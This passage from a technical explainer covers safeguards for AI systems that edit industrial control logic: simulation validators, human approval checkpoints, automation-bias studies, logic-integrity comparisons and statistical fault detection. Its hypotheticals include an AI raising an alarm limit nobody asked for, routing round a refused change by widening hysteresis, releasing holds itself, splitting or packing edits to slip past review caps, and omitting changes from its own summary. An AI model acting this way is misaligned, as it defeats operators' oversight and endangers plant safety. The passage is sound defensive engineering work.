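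In the reactor, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs, taking about 52 seconds on average, and GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 23, taking about 43 seconds. When the cooling surface became fouled, the temperature kept rising even as the cooling valve opened further. More cooling was no longer possible, so the solution was to reduce the inlet flow, which lowers both the heat from the reaction and the output. When the cooling valve was stuck, GPT-4.1-mini typically needed about two retries to find safe setpoints. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four of ten runs, and the other six failed despite retries.

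A reactor run could fail without the reactor becoming unsafe. Vyas and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the AI used up its five retries and the fallback took over, even if the plant kept operating. The validator worked as intended in those runs.

With only ten runs per fault, even ten successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. For GPT-4.1-mini's 50 successes in the mixing plant, the limit is about 6%, if the five faults are equally difficult. The AI also had an easier job than an operator, because the researchers assumed that the monitoring software would tell it where the fault was. But both models were lightweight even for their time, and a stronger one would probably do better.

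The two models came from the same company and were used in the same procedure, yet with the stuck cooling valve one succeeded every time and the other failed more than half the time. Replacing the language model therefore needs its own check, even if the PLC program and the validator stay the same. In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues recommend using a fixed model version, logging it with every decision and replaying a set of recorded faults before each update.

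### If the plant model is wrong

The main objection to a simulation-based validator is that if its model of the plant is wrong, it can approve a harmful action and give operators false confidence in it. The experiments so far don't resolve this objection. In Vyas and Mercangöz's study, the validator's model was an exact copy of the simulated plant and started from its true state. A real validator has to start from sensor readings, so if the tank's level reading is a sixth too low, the simulation starts with the level a sixth too low as well.

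The simulated plant was also paused while the AI and the validator worked. In a running plant, the process would keep changing before the action took effect. Over 50 seconds, the level in the tank with the inlet valve stuck at 60% would rise by 12.5 centimetres, which is manageable. With the valve fully open, it would rise by 62.5 centimetres and pass the high alarm.

One response is to test each action on a range of models. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes a filter that does this for machines that wind flexible material from one roll to another. Every change the AI proposes must first work in simulation, and the test also includes the worst case within the uncertainty of the model's parameters.

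A validator using the model that omits the tank's clogged filter would approve a steady draw of 90 litres a second, more than the pipe can deliver. It would reject the draw if it allowed for an inflow up to 20% below the predicted maximum of 100 litres a second. But the plant would then lose the use of the last 20 litres a second even when the filter was clean, and the validator could still approve a draw the pipe couldn't supply if the clog cut the inflow by more than 20%.

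A more general approach is to make the model's error part of the calculation. *Robust Data-Driven Control for Nonlinear Systems Using their Digital Twins* (2025) writes the real plant's behaviour as

$$f(x,u) = \hat f(x,u) + \Delta(x,u)$$

where $x$ is the state of the plant, $u$ is the control action, $\hat f$ is the digital twin's prediction and $\Delta$ is the difference between the twin and the plant. A validator could then accept an action only if it stays safe for every $\Delta$ up to some limit. Someone has to justify that limit with measurements, and the plant may later change.

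Small errors also add up over time. If the model's inflow is wrong by 1 litre a second and no controller corrects the level, the prediction is off by 45 centimetres after half an hour, almost the distance between the tank's setpoint and its high alarm. A shorter simulation would be more accurate but would miss slower problems. Even Vyas and Mercangöz's 30-minute simulations would be too short to reveal the creeping drain valve, which took more than three weeks to use up the inlet valve's capacity.

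Some evidence suggests that an imperfect model is better than none. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports tests of a vehicle safety filter whose model overestimated the ground's friction. When friction was 15% lower than the model assumed, the vehicle's planner was unsafe on 3 of 16 test layouts without the filter and on none with it. When friction was 30% lower, the planner was unsafe on 7 layouts without the filter and 1 with it. The sample is small, and the difference at 30% falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Overestimating friction is also a simpler error than leaving a valve or a leak out of the model.

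Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their digital twin can test actions only against faults that someone has modelled. If the tank had a leak that the model left out, the validator might approve a larger draw than the tank could support. Testing a wider range of parameters would help only if that range happened to cover the lost water. Rules that don't depend on a prediction, such as a ban on increasing the draw when the measured level is below 1.5 metres, would still work. This limitation is a good reason to combine simulation with fixed rules and to keep a fallback that doesn't rely on the same model.

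## Human approval at changes of state

A validator can reject a change that breaks a rule or fails in simulation, but it can't check whether the change is what the plant's operators wanted. Plants can therefore add checkpoints, which are intervention points tied to a change of state. At a checkpoint, the process or the change waits until stated conditions are met or a person approves.

CISA and its partners recommend "state changes" that let a human intervene, but they don't specify what changes state. It could be the process, which may be filling, running normally or draining, or the modification to the control logic, which may be proposed, simulated, approved, on trial or permanent. A plant can use both kinds of state change.

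### Waiting points in the process

A permissive is a condition that must be true before a step can begin. When the water tank starts up, the permissives for the outlet pump might be a level reading of at least 1.5 metres and a signal that the outlet valve is open. The PLC tests them on every scan, and the pump does not start until both are true.

A hold point stops the sequence until a person acts. For example, once the tank has filled, the operator might have to compare the level on the screen with a gauge on the tank wall before pressing "continue". This would expose the edit that made the PLC calculate only five sixths of the true level, because the screen would show 1.5 metres and the gauge 1.8. In a batch chemical plant, a reactor might not start heating until the laboratory has confirmed the mixture.

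A hold for human approval is safe only at a point where the process can safely be paused. Cold water can stand in a tank for hours, but a reaction that gives off heat will continue during a hold, so the hold should come before heating starts.

In a batch plant, loading an AI's edit mid-batch can also make the controller repeat a step. Suppose a batch has reached step 4 when an AI inserts a new step near the start of the sequence. The controller's step counter still reads 4, but step 4 is now the old step 3, so the reactor may receive the same ingredient twice. A plant can prevent this by loading new versions only between batches.

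An AI with write access might also be able to delete a permissive or press "continue" itself, so the confirmation has to come from an account or physical button that the AI can't use. CISA and its partners recommend logging the AI under an identity separate from those of people and other machines, which would at least show afterwards who released the hold.

### The run/program switch

The key switch on many PLCs has three positions. In Run, the PLC runs its program and does not accept a new one. In Program, it accepts a new program but stops running the current one. In Remote, software on the network can switch the PLC between these two modes.

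When a PLC's key switch is in Run, someone has to turn it at the cabinet before an AI can load a program. But while the switch is in Program or Remote, any tool with access can load any program, approved or not. In the Triton attack, staff had left the safety controllers' keys in Program, which let the intruders load their code. The switch usually doesn't block new setpoints, because operators need to change them while the plant runs, so it gives little protection against a supervisory agent that acts by changing setpoints.

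By loading all approved programs at a fixed time each day, staff can keep the key switch in Run most of the time, even if an AI produces dozens of programs a day. Kersting and Benndorf describe only the engineer's confirmation for their laboratory set-up, and mention no key switch, second approver or trial period.

### One change from proposal to permanent use

Suppose demand on the tank settles each morning at 100 litres a second, the most the inlet valve can supply when fully open, and then rises to 106 for ten minutes. The tank loses 3,600 litres, the level falls from 2.0 to 1.1 metres, and the low alarm sounds. An engineer asks an AI to prevent the alarm.

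The AI proposes a setpoint of 2.4 metres ahead of the peak. Since this is only 10 centimetres below the high alarm, the AI also raises the alarm limit from 2.5 to 2.7 metres, which nobody asked it to do. The reviewer needs to see a comparison of the old and new logic, including settings, and a list of every interlock and alarm that the change affects. Ordinary software should produce both from the two versions, because a summary written by the AI might leave out the new alarm limit.

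The simulation comes next and should cover the morning peak and at least one failure that the change could make worse, such as the inlet valve sticking fully open while users draw 50 litres a second. The table shows what the reviewer would see, with the times to overflow if the safety system fails to trip.

| | Current logic | First proposal | Revised proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoint before the peak | 2.0 m | 2.4 m | 2.2 m |
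| High alarm | 2.5 m | 2.7 m | 2.5 m |
| Lowest level during the peak | 1.1 m | 1.5 m | 1.3 m |
| Valve stuck open: failure to overflow | 80 s | 48 s | 64 s |
| Valve stuck open: alarm to overflow | 40 s | 24 s | 40 s |

The first proposal stops the low alarm, as the engineer asked. But with the new logic, an operator who needs 30 seconds to respond to the high alarm could no longer prevent an overflow. The reviewer sends the proposal back, and the AI proposes a setpoint of 2.2 metres with the old alarm limit. The level stays 10 centimetres above the low alarm, and the operator has as much time to respond to the high alarm as with the current logic.

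A checkpoint works better if the reviewer can amend a proposal as well as accept or refuse it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this option in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, software for building AI agents. The software can request a simple confirmation from the user or hand over control so that a person can change the parameters first.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to let AI agents do, points out that agents look for another path after a refusal. If a reviewer refuses to let an AI raise the high alarm's limit, the AI could instead widen the hysteresis so that the alarm never clears. The reviewer should therefore prohibit the effect ("do not weaken the high alarm"), and someone should add a validator rule that covers every setting of that alarm.

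The plant may require two people to approve a change, such as a control engineer and an operator who runs the tank. If each missed one faulty change in five, independently of the other, both would miss only one in 25. But if they read the same incomplete summary, or the operator signs because the engineer already has, the second signature adds little. Each should review the comparison of the old and new versions and decide before seeing the other's verdict. Their approval should cover one exact file, as in SemaPLC, where any edit cancels the checks passed earlier. They also need to know where the old version is, who can restore it, how long that takes and whether anyone has tested the restoration.

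CISA and its partners advise testing an AI system first on dedicated test equipment, then on a realistic non-production system that includes real hardware, and only then in production. A trial period applies the same caution to a single change. The new logic runs the real tank until a set date, when the old logic returns unless someone has confirmed the new one. If the new logic stayed by default, a forgotten trial would become permanent without anyone checking the results.

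A one-week trial of the new setpoint would cover seven morning peaks. Whoever confirms the setpoint should see the lowest level each morning, any new alarms, and the valve positions before and during the trial. Comparing the valve positions might reveal the creeping drain valve, which would move the inlet valve by 14 percentage points in a week while the level looked normal. The trial would not reveal a wrong response to a failed level transmitter unless someone simulated the failure during it, with an operator ready to take over. A fault that overflows the tank in 80 seconds needs an automatic trip, because an expiry date a week away would be too late to stop it.

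Restoring the old program is also a change, and it can cause a disturbance. If the program restarts with last week's stored values, the inlet valve will jump to last week's position. The procedure should copy the valve's current position into the old program and wait for a calm period outside the morning peak.

When the change becomes permanent, engineers still have to update the recorded time to overflow, in this example from 80 seconds to 64. The law also requires many hazardous sites to have procedures for such changes.

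A supervisory agent responding to a pump failure can't wait for these checkpoints. Plant staff can instead put a range of actions through them in advance, such as setpoints between 1.8 and 2.2 metres. The agent can then act at once within the approved range, but needs a person's approval for anything outside it.

### Forty changes in a shift

If AI systems propose 40 changes in a 12-hour shift and each takes 15 minutes to review, the reviews take 10 hours, leaving one reviewer two hours for everything else, including breaks. Reviews may also take longer than 15 minutes. Koziolek and colleagues estimated a median of 43 minutes to check one section of AI-generated logic, and at that rate 40 sections would take almost 29 hours.

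The changes also have to queue. If they arrive at random and the reviewer does nothing else, the average wait before a review starts is, in the long run,

$$W = \frac{\rho\,s}{2(1-\rho)}$$

where $s$ is the time per review and $\rho$ is the share of the shift spent reviewing. With $s$ = 15 minutes and $\rho$ = 10/12, the wait is 37.5 minutes. With 20 changes instead of 40, it falls to about 5 minutes. Halving the number of changes cuts the wait by much more than half, so a cap on the rate relieves a lot of the pressure to hurry.

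The cap should count the settings that a change alters, or an AI could meet it by packing 20 edits into one proposal. Limiting how many changes are on trial at once also helps, because if the tank has three and its level starts to swing, the operator won't know which one to reverse.

Sorting changes by risk also saves time. Suppose 4 of the 40 changes affect an interlock or alarm and get 45 minutes of review each, 12 noticeably alter tuning or setpoints and get 10 minutes each, and 24 are small adjustments within approved ranges. The validator handles those 24, and the reviewer examines a random 4 of them for 15 minutes each. The total review time is 6 hours, but a single faulty change among the 24 has only a one-in-six chance of human review.

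Fixed rules about what a change touches should determine which changes need human approval, because an AI that misunderstands a change will probably misjudge its risk too. The rules also have to add up small changes to the same setting. Good rules are hard to write. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment with general-purpose AI agents that sometimes tried to do more than their task required. In an initial sample of 94 participants, those who wrote their own permission rules blocked 25 percentage points less of this overreach than those who decided on actions as they came up. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the true difference could be about 10 to 40 points. Process engineers would probably write better rules for their own plant, but the rules would still need testing on known faulty changes before use.

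### How often people catch wrong advice

There appears to be no published experiment in which plant operators review an AI's changes to control logic. The nearest evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice and discount information that contradicts it.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports the most informative test in a simulated control task. The researchers trained 56 engineering students to supervise a spacecraft's life-support system and diagnose faults such as blocked valves and defective sensors. Fourteen worked without help. The other 42 had an automated aid that proposed diagnoses, and the researchers warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. After 18 correct diagnoses in the main experiment, the aid gave a wrong one.

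Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without one diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to spot the mistake. Only the students who caught it spent longer on each reading than they had before. A log showing that a reviewer opened the comparison and the simulation is therefore weak evidence of a real review.

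The aid still helped when it was right, raising correct diagnoses to about 100%, compared with 91% for students working alone. On these figures, people with the aid would make fewer mistakes overall as long as it was wrong less than about one time in five. But this counts every mistake equally, and in a plant, the rare approval that disables an alarm may matter much more than other mistakes.

Manzey and colleagues also found signs that people lose skill when automation does the work and they only watch or confirm. One version of the aid carried out the whole response once the student had confirmed it. When the researchers took the aid away, students who had used this version kept the oxygen level in range slightly less well than at the start, while students who had carried out the steps themselves had improved.

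Newer control-room experiments have mostly tested whether AI advice helps. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) split 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups of 23 and had them run a simulated formaldehyde plant. The first group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second had prioritised alarms, the third had on-screen procedures as well, and the fourth had an AI that detected faults early and listed the steps to recover. The researchers analysed data from 87 participants.

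In the two simpler scenarios, a failed pressure controller and a failed nitrogen supply, the group with the AI reacted and recovered faster than the group with only prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. In the third, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. The AI made no significant difference to errors or outcomes in that scenario. Prioritising the alarms did reduce errors (p = 0.034), but this is weak evidence because the study made dozens of comparisons. The experiment compared people with and without the AI, so it can't show how many would have caught bad advice from it.

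*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 47 participants using the same simulated plant. AI support improved performance and reduced workload, but the paper is inconsistent about its effect on situation awareness, an operator's grasp of what the plant is doing and what will happen next. The abstract reports an increase, while the introduction cites a possible decrease and over-reliance on the AI as risks.

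Experienced operators may also behave differently from students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator. It did not find the trade-off predicted by an influential theory, in which more automation improves routine work but makes people worse at handling its failures. This counts against a general claim that automation makes operators helpless, but the aid in the 2012 experiment misled people regardless of how much it automated.

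A wrong diagnosis is also a fairly simple failure. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes cases where automatic systems work against each other or hide a failed component from the operators. The tank's level controller hides the creeping drain valve by compensating for it. In October 2024, the Halden Project, a Norwegian nuclear research programme, was planning simulator experiments on such failures with individual operators.

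### When approval becomes a formality

Approval tends to become a formality when requests are frequent and almost always fine. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring complacency, cites research in which people detected fewer failures when the automation was more reliable. If one change in 200 is faulty, a reviewer who sees 20 changes a shift will see a faulty one about every ten shifts and will be right to approve all the others.

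Software developers already approve AI agents' actions in this way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, which some users chose to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Similarly, an operator asked to approve "download block 14" could not tell from the request what the download would change.

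Even people who read the prompts miss many overreaching actions. In the permission-policy experiment, participants who decided on actions as they came up approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40%. That is close to the 43% of students who followed the wrong diagnosis in 2012, although the tasks were very different.

One counterargument is that experienced users move from approving each action to supervising the agent. According to the Singapore Consensus, data from Anthropic suggest that these users auto-approve actions more often but also interrupt the agent more often. This can work for software, where an interruption usually comes in time. On a plant, it works only if the fault is visible and develops slowly enough for the person watching to respond. Neither the creeping drain valve nor the stuck inlet valve meets both conditions.

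### When approval still catches faults

Approval is most useful when changes are few, the old logic can safely keep running during the review, and the reviewer can see what the change does to the plant, as with a new start-up sequence. For a stream of setpoint changes during an alarm flood, the plant should rely on approved ranges and automatic limits instead.

An imperfect reviewer still removes some faults. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 24 of 42 students caught the wrong diagnosis, so review by these students would cut such errors by a factor of 2.3. That reduction is useful but well short of the factor of ten that HSE allows for an operator's response to a good alarm. Control logic is also harder to check than a diagnosis that two to four readings can disprove.

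Expertise reduces automation bias, but it is hard to say by how much. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four, with much weaker evidence of it where experts did tasks from their real work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found participants from the US Military Academy less prone to it than the general public. But the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%. Reading mammograms is close to radiologists' daily work, so senior engineers at a plant may not be immune either.

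The design of the approval screen also affects whether reviewers reject faulty changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations and were less likely to correct errors when doing so took extra effort. If approving the tank's new setpoint takes one click and refusing it requires a written report, some faulty changes will get through for that reason alone. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, propose adding friction that makes people think before they accept advice. For the tank, the screen could require a prediction of how the change will affect the time from alarm to overflow before showing the simulated answer. This takes time, so it suits the 4 high-risk changes in the shift better than all 40.

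Reviewers may also do better if they have seen the AI fail. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues had an automated aid give half of 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start. All the students received a wrong diagnosis at the end. Two of the 44 who had seen the early failure followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen only correct diagnoses. The early failure affected students' checking for the whole session, even as their trust in the aid recovered. If reviewers missed 2 in 44 errors, review would reduce the number that get through by a factor of 22. But with only two misses observed, the true miss rate could be as high as about 15%, which would make the factor less than seven.

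A plant could apply this by adding known faulty changes to the review queue and blocking them from reaching a controller. It would also learn how many its reviewers miss, which it can't learn from an approval log. The reviewers might not improve, since *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of doctors' software, notes that exposure to failures, training and reminders to verify have had little success elsewhere. But the plant could still use their measured miss rate to set its cap on changes.

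## Detecting a bad change after it is running

Reviewers will sometimes approve a faulty change, and an AI may make one that nobody approved. To keep the detection lag short, a plant can monitor the AI, the process and the logic in its controllers. The table shows which kinds of monitoring would detect each of four faults in the small water tank.

| Fault | Comparing the logic | Monitoring the process | Monitoring the AI |
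|---|---|---|---|
| The AI raises the high alarm limit without approval | Yes, at the next comparison | No, as long as the level stays normal | Possibly, as an unusual action |
| An approved edit makes the drain valve creep open | No | Yes, within about a day | No, if the AI only wrote the code |
| A filter clogs and the AI's forecasts become wrong | No | Yes | Yes |
| An approved edit mishandles a failed level transmitter | No | Only once the transmitter fails | No |

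The last fault gives no sign until the transmitter fails, so the plant has to find it by testing before the edit goes live.

### Comparing the running logic with an approved copy

The plant keeps a copy of every approved program and its settings on a computer that the AI can't write to. At regular intervals, software reads the program from the PLC and compares it with that copy. If the comparison runs every hour, it detects an unapproved edit after half an hour on average and an hour at most, even if the edit hasn't affected the process yet.

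Comparing the running program with the approved copy can't reveal a mistake that a reviewer approved, because both contain it. For example, if a reviewer approves an edit that makes a drain valve slowly open, the running program will still match the approved copy when the tank runs low three weeks later.

Settings need a looser comparison than code, since operators change some of them every day. The approved copy could hold a range for the level setpoint, such as 1.8 to 2.2 metres, but exact values for alarm limits, hysteresis and interlocks. The comparison should also cover a learned controller's trained parameters and a supervisory agent's prompt and model version.

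Detailed official advice on finding altered PLC programs appears in the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The FBI, CISA and five other US agencies published this advisory in April 2026 and extended it on 22 July. It deals with intruders, but most of its detection advice would also help against an AI's unapproved edits:

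- Use the PLC maker's integrity-checking tools, and also compare the running program by eye with logic known to be good.
- Check reusable code modules, which Rockwell Automation calls Add-On Instructions, and the configuration of inputs and outputs.
- Check the program before turning the key switch to Run, because the switch locks in whatever program the PLC holds.
- Check that a backup is clean before restoring it.
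- Review the logs and configurations of connected devices, such as operator screens and workstations.
- Watch for configuration changes, and for network commands that change a PLC's operating mode or modify its program.

The July update added the advice on reusable modules. Many parts of a program can call the same module, so one edit can have wide effects. Suppose 12 tanks share the module that converts the transmitter's signal into a level, and an AI's edit to it introduces the scaling error described earlier. All 12 readings are now a sixth too low, but a reviewer who compares only each tank's own program with its earlier version will find no changes.

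The advice on backups matters for slow faults because, if the plant keeps nightly backups for two weeks, all of them will contain the faulty drain logic by the time the low alarm sounds.

Monitoring network commands can reveal a download within seconds, much sooner than an hourly comparison would. But an AI with permission to load programs sends the same commands in its normal work, so the monitor has to check each download against the list of approved changes.

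### Logging who changed what

A useful log entry records the time, the old and new values, the approval that covers the change, and who or what made it. CISA and its partners recommend giving the AI a separate identity, which also lets the log distinguish its edits from an engineer's. Software can then match log entries with approvals. It should raise an alarm if a change has no approval or if an approved change was never made, because the plant is then not running the logic its reviewers think it is.

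The log also helps staff find the cause of a process fault. An operator who sees the inlet valve at an odd position can look up what changed recently. At 40 changes per 12-hour shift, though, a week's log contains 560 entries, so the operator also needs an estimate of when the fault began, which the cumulative-sum test described below provides.

### Limits and residuals

An ordinary limit alarm compares one reading with a fixed value, usually well away from normal operation. A statistical limit is much closer, often three standard deviations from the average. The standard deviation measures how widely normal readings scatter. If the scatter follows a bell curve, 0.27% of normal readings fall outside these limits by chance. That is one false alarm every 370 readings on average, according to *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a tutorial from the statistical software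 maker JMP.

Tighter limits on the tank's level would not reveal the creeping drain valve, because feedback holds the level steady. A residual can reveal it. This is the difference between a measured value and the value that a model of normal operation predicts. The tank's inlet admits one litre a second for each per cent the valve is open, so in steady operation the opening $u_t$, in per cent, should equal the metered demand $d_t$, in litres a second. The residual is

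$$r_t = u_t - d_t$$

A valve opening of 59% is unremarkable in a tank with varying demand, but if users are drawing only 55 litres a second, the valve is 4 percentage points further open than expected, and this residual needs an explanation. The residual doesn't identify the cause, because a clogged inlet filter would also force the valve to open further than demand requires.

### The cumulative-sum test

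A small, lasting residual may never cross a three-standard-deviation limit. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until together they become convincing. First divide each residual by its standard deviation to get $z_t$. Then keep two running sums, one for upward shifts and one for downward shifts:

$$S^+_t = \max(0,\; S^+_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$
$$S^-_t = \max(0,\; S^-_{t-1} - z_t - k)$$

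The alarm sounds when either sum exceeds a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ keeps ordinary noise from accumulating, and neither sum can fall below zero. With $k = 0.5$, successive values of 1.2, 0.3 and 1.6 move the upper sum from 0 to 0.7, then to 0.5, then to 1.6.

*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of university lecture slides, recommends an allowance of half the shift that the plant wants to catch. This gives the shortest average delay in detecting a shift of that size for a given false-alarm rate. For a shift of one standard deviation, the allowance is 0.5, so the upper sum rises by $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ per sample on average and should take about 10 samples to reach a threshold of 5.

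JMP's published table gives 10.4 and compares the test with a plain three-standard-deviation limit. At one sample a minute, the table's figures are average times in minutes.

| Shift (standard deviations) | Plain limit | Cumulative sum ($k$ = 0.5, $h$ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

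The cumulative sum detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the plain limit and gives slightly fewer false alarms. For shifts above about 2.5 standard deviations, the plain limit is faster, so a plant has good reason to use both.

A false alarm every 465 minutes is one every 7 hours 45 minutes, or about three a day. An operator could live with that for one tank, but a plant that monitors 50 quantities this way would get about 155 false alarms a day. Raising the threshold helps a great deal. A standard approximation for the average number of samples before one of the two sums reaches the threshold is

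$$L \approx \frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad \Delta = \delta - k, \quad b = h + 1.166$$

where $\delta$ is the shift in standard deviations. For false alarms, $\delta$ is zero, and the result has to be halved because either sum can trigger the alarm. With $h = 5$, the formula gives 10.3 and 469 samples, close to JMP's figures. The table uses JMP's figures for a threshold of 5 and the formula for the other two.

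| Threshold | Time to detect a shift of one standard deviation | Time between false alarms, one quantity | False alarms a day, 50 quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 minutes | 7.8 hours | 155 |
| 8 | 16 minutes | 6.6 days | 7.5 |
| 10 | 20 minutes | 49 days | 1 |

Doubling the threshold doubles the detection delay but cuts false alarms by a factor of about 150. The extra ten minutes make no difference for a slow fault. Suppose the residual for the tank's inlet valve has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The creeping drain valve shifts the residual by that much in a day. Even with a threshold of 10, the test needs only about 20 minutes to detect a shift of that size, so it should raise an alarm within about a day, three weeks before the low-level alarm.

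When the alarm sounds, the last time the sum was zero gives a rough estimate of when the shift began. For a fault that grows slowly, the estimate will be late, by up to a day in this example, so the operator should search the change log from somewhat before the estimated time.

These calculations assume that the noise in each reading is independent of the noise in the previous one. Readings taken a minute apart in a real tank tend to be similar, which makes false alarms more frequent. The times are also averages, and SigmaXL, another maker of statistical software, notes that individual times vary widely. A plant should therefore run the test on its own records of normal operation before choosing a threshold.

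### Detection times on a simulated chemical plant

Most research on fault detection uses the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated chemical plant mentioned earlier. Most recent studies use a version that records 52 variables, including valve positions, every three minutes. Each test lasts 48 hours, and one of 20 faults begins eight hours in.

*Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) compares five detectors. One raises an alarm when any variable goes beyond three standard deviations. Another uses linear regression to predict each variable from all the others and adds up the residuals. A third, an LSTM neural network, looks for unusual sequences. The table shows the percentage of samples that these three classified correctly for five of the faults. A detector that never raised an alarm would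 score about 17%, because the first eight hours are fault-free.

| Fault | Plain limits | LSTM | Regression residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden change in reactor cooling-water temperature (fault 4) | 87.1 | 98.5 | 99.7 |
| Sudden change in condenser cooling-water temperature (5) | 41.0 | 28.6 | 99.7 |
| Sticking reactor cooling valve (14) | 87.1 | 98.6 | 99.7 |
| Random variation in a feed temperature (10) | 49.3 | 20.7 | 66.1 |
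| Undisclosed (19) | 42.3 | 22.8 | 69.4 |

The researchers don't report detection delay, but their best accuracy scores imply an upper limit on it. A score of 99.7% over 48 hours means the detector misclassified about 3 of 960 samples, which were taken three minutes apart. Even if those were the first three samples after the fault began, the detector raised the alarm within about 12 minutes.

Fault 5 shows the value of residuals most clearly. The control loops compensate for it, so most variables return to their usual ranges and plain limits miss much of the fault. The regression models probably still detect it because the cooling valve's position no longer fits the temperatures. When the researchers broke down the alarm for fault 4 by variable, the flow of reactor cooling water, which the controller adjusts, contributed by far the most.

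A more complex model isn't necessarily better. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026), by the same team, tested a neural network that learns which sensors are related. The score is the probability that the network rates a faulty stretch of data as more suspicious than a normal one, so 0.5 is chance. The network averaged 0.77 but scored only 0.515 on fault 4, which simple regression had caught almost perfectly. One likely reason is that the researchers subtracted the average from each two-and-a-half-hour stretch of data to make the network less sensitive to absolute values. This removes a steady offset, such as the one that appears when a cooling valve settles at a new position.

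Nearly every method fails to detect three of the faults. In the same experiment, the neural network scored 0.50 for a sudden change in the temperature of one feed (fault 3), 0.54 for random variation in that temperature (fault 9) and 0.52 for a sticking condenser cooling valve (fault 15). The team notes that researchers widely regard these faults as undetectable and usually leave them out, as it did in its own comparison of five detectors. This makes published averages higher than they would be with all 20 faults. The neural network's average, for example, rises from 0.77 to 0.82.

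A fault that leaves almost no trace in 52 variables is probably doing little harm at the time. But a valve that sticks slightly in steady operation could matter a lot when the plant suddenly needs more cooling.

Other recent studies also find that some faults are much harder to detect than others. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) reports the best overall score among the methods it compares, 0.896 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed faults and false alarms, but describes nine of 21 faults as challenging. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) simulated faults 3, 4 and 9 at no more than a tenth of their usual size, each in only one of ten copies of the plant. Principal component analysis, a widely used method, detected none of them, although fault 4 is easy to detect at full size.

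Small shifts also take longer to detect. *Causality-informed Anomaly Detection in Partially Observable Sensor Networks* (2025) measured average detection delays on artificial data when a monitor could observe only some of the variables at once. With ten variables, its method needed about 4 samples to detect a shift of 2 units and 62 samples to detect a shift of 0.25. With 100 variables, these delays rose to 6 and 124 samples.

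The sampling rate limits how quickly a detector can catch a problem. A detector that needs three samples at three-minute intervals can take up to nine minutes. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulation, a failed pump stopped the plant sooner than that, in 6.9 minutes.

### From the simulator to a real plant

The disclosed Tennessee Eastman faults affect feeds, cooling water, reaction rates and valves, not control logic, so they provide only indirect evidence about an AI's mistakes. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) calls the Tennessee Eastman data "considerably better behaved than real process data" and says that machine learning anomaly detection methods remain largely unvalidated on real industrial data.

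In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, a study at Argonne National Laboratory, Blakely (2026) added the same kinds of artificial disturbance to data from the Tennessee Eastman simulator and from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. Detection rates were lower on the real facility's data, by amounts that varied between detectors, and neural networks did worst. The two plants are very different, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from using real data. It does show that operators shouldn't rely on a detection rate measured elsewhere.

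Blakely also fixed the false-alarm rate in advance, which makes the results easier to relate to a control room. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means about 29 false alarms a day, and 0.1% means about three. Many papers report only a score averaged over all possible thresholds, including thresholds that no operator would tolerate.

### Monitoring the AI

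The first thing to monitor is the AI's inputs. If a learned controller was trained on demands between 30 and 95 litres a second, software can flag a demand of 106 as outside that range before the controller behaves abnormally. A language model has no such training range for the plant, but its engineers can record the conditions in which they tested it and flag anything outside them.

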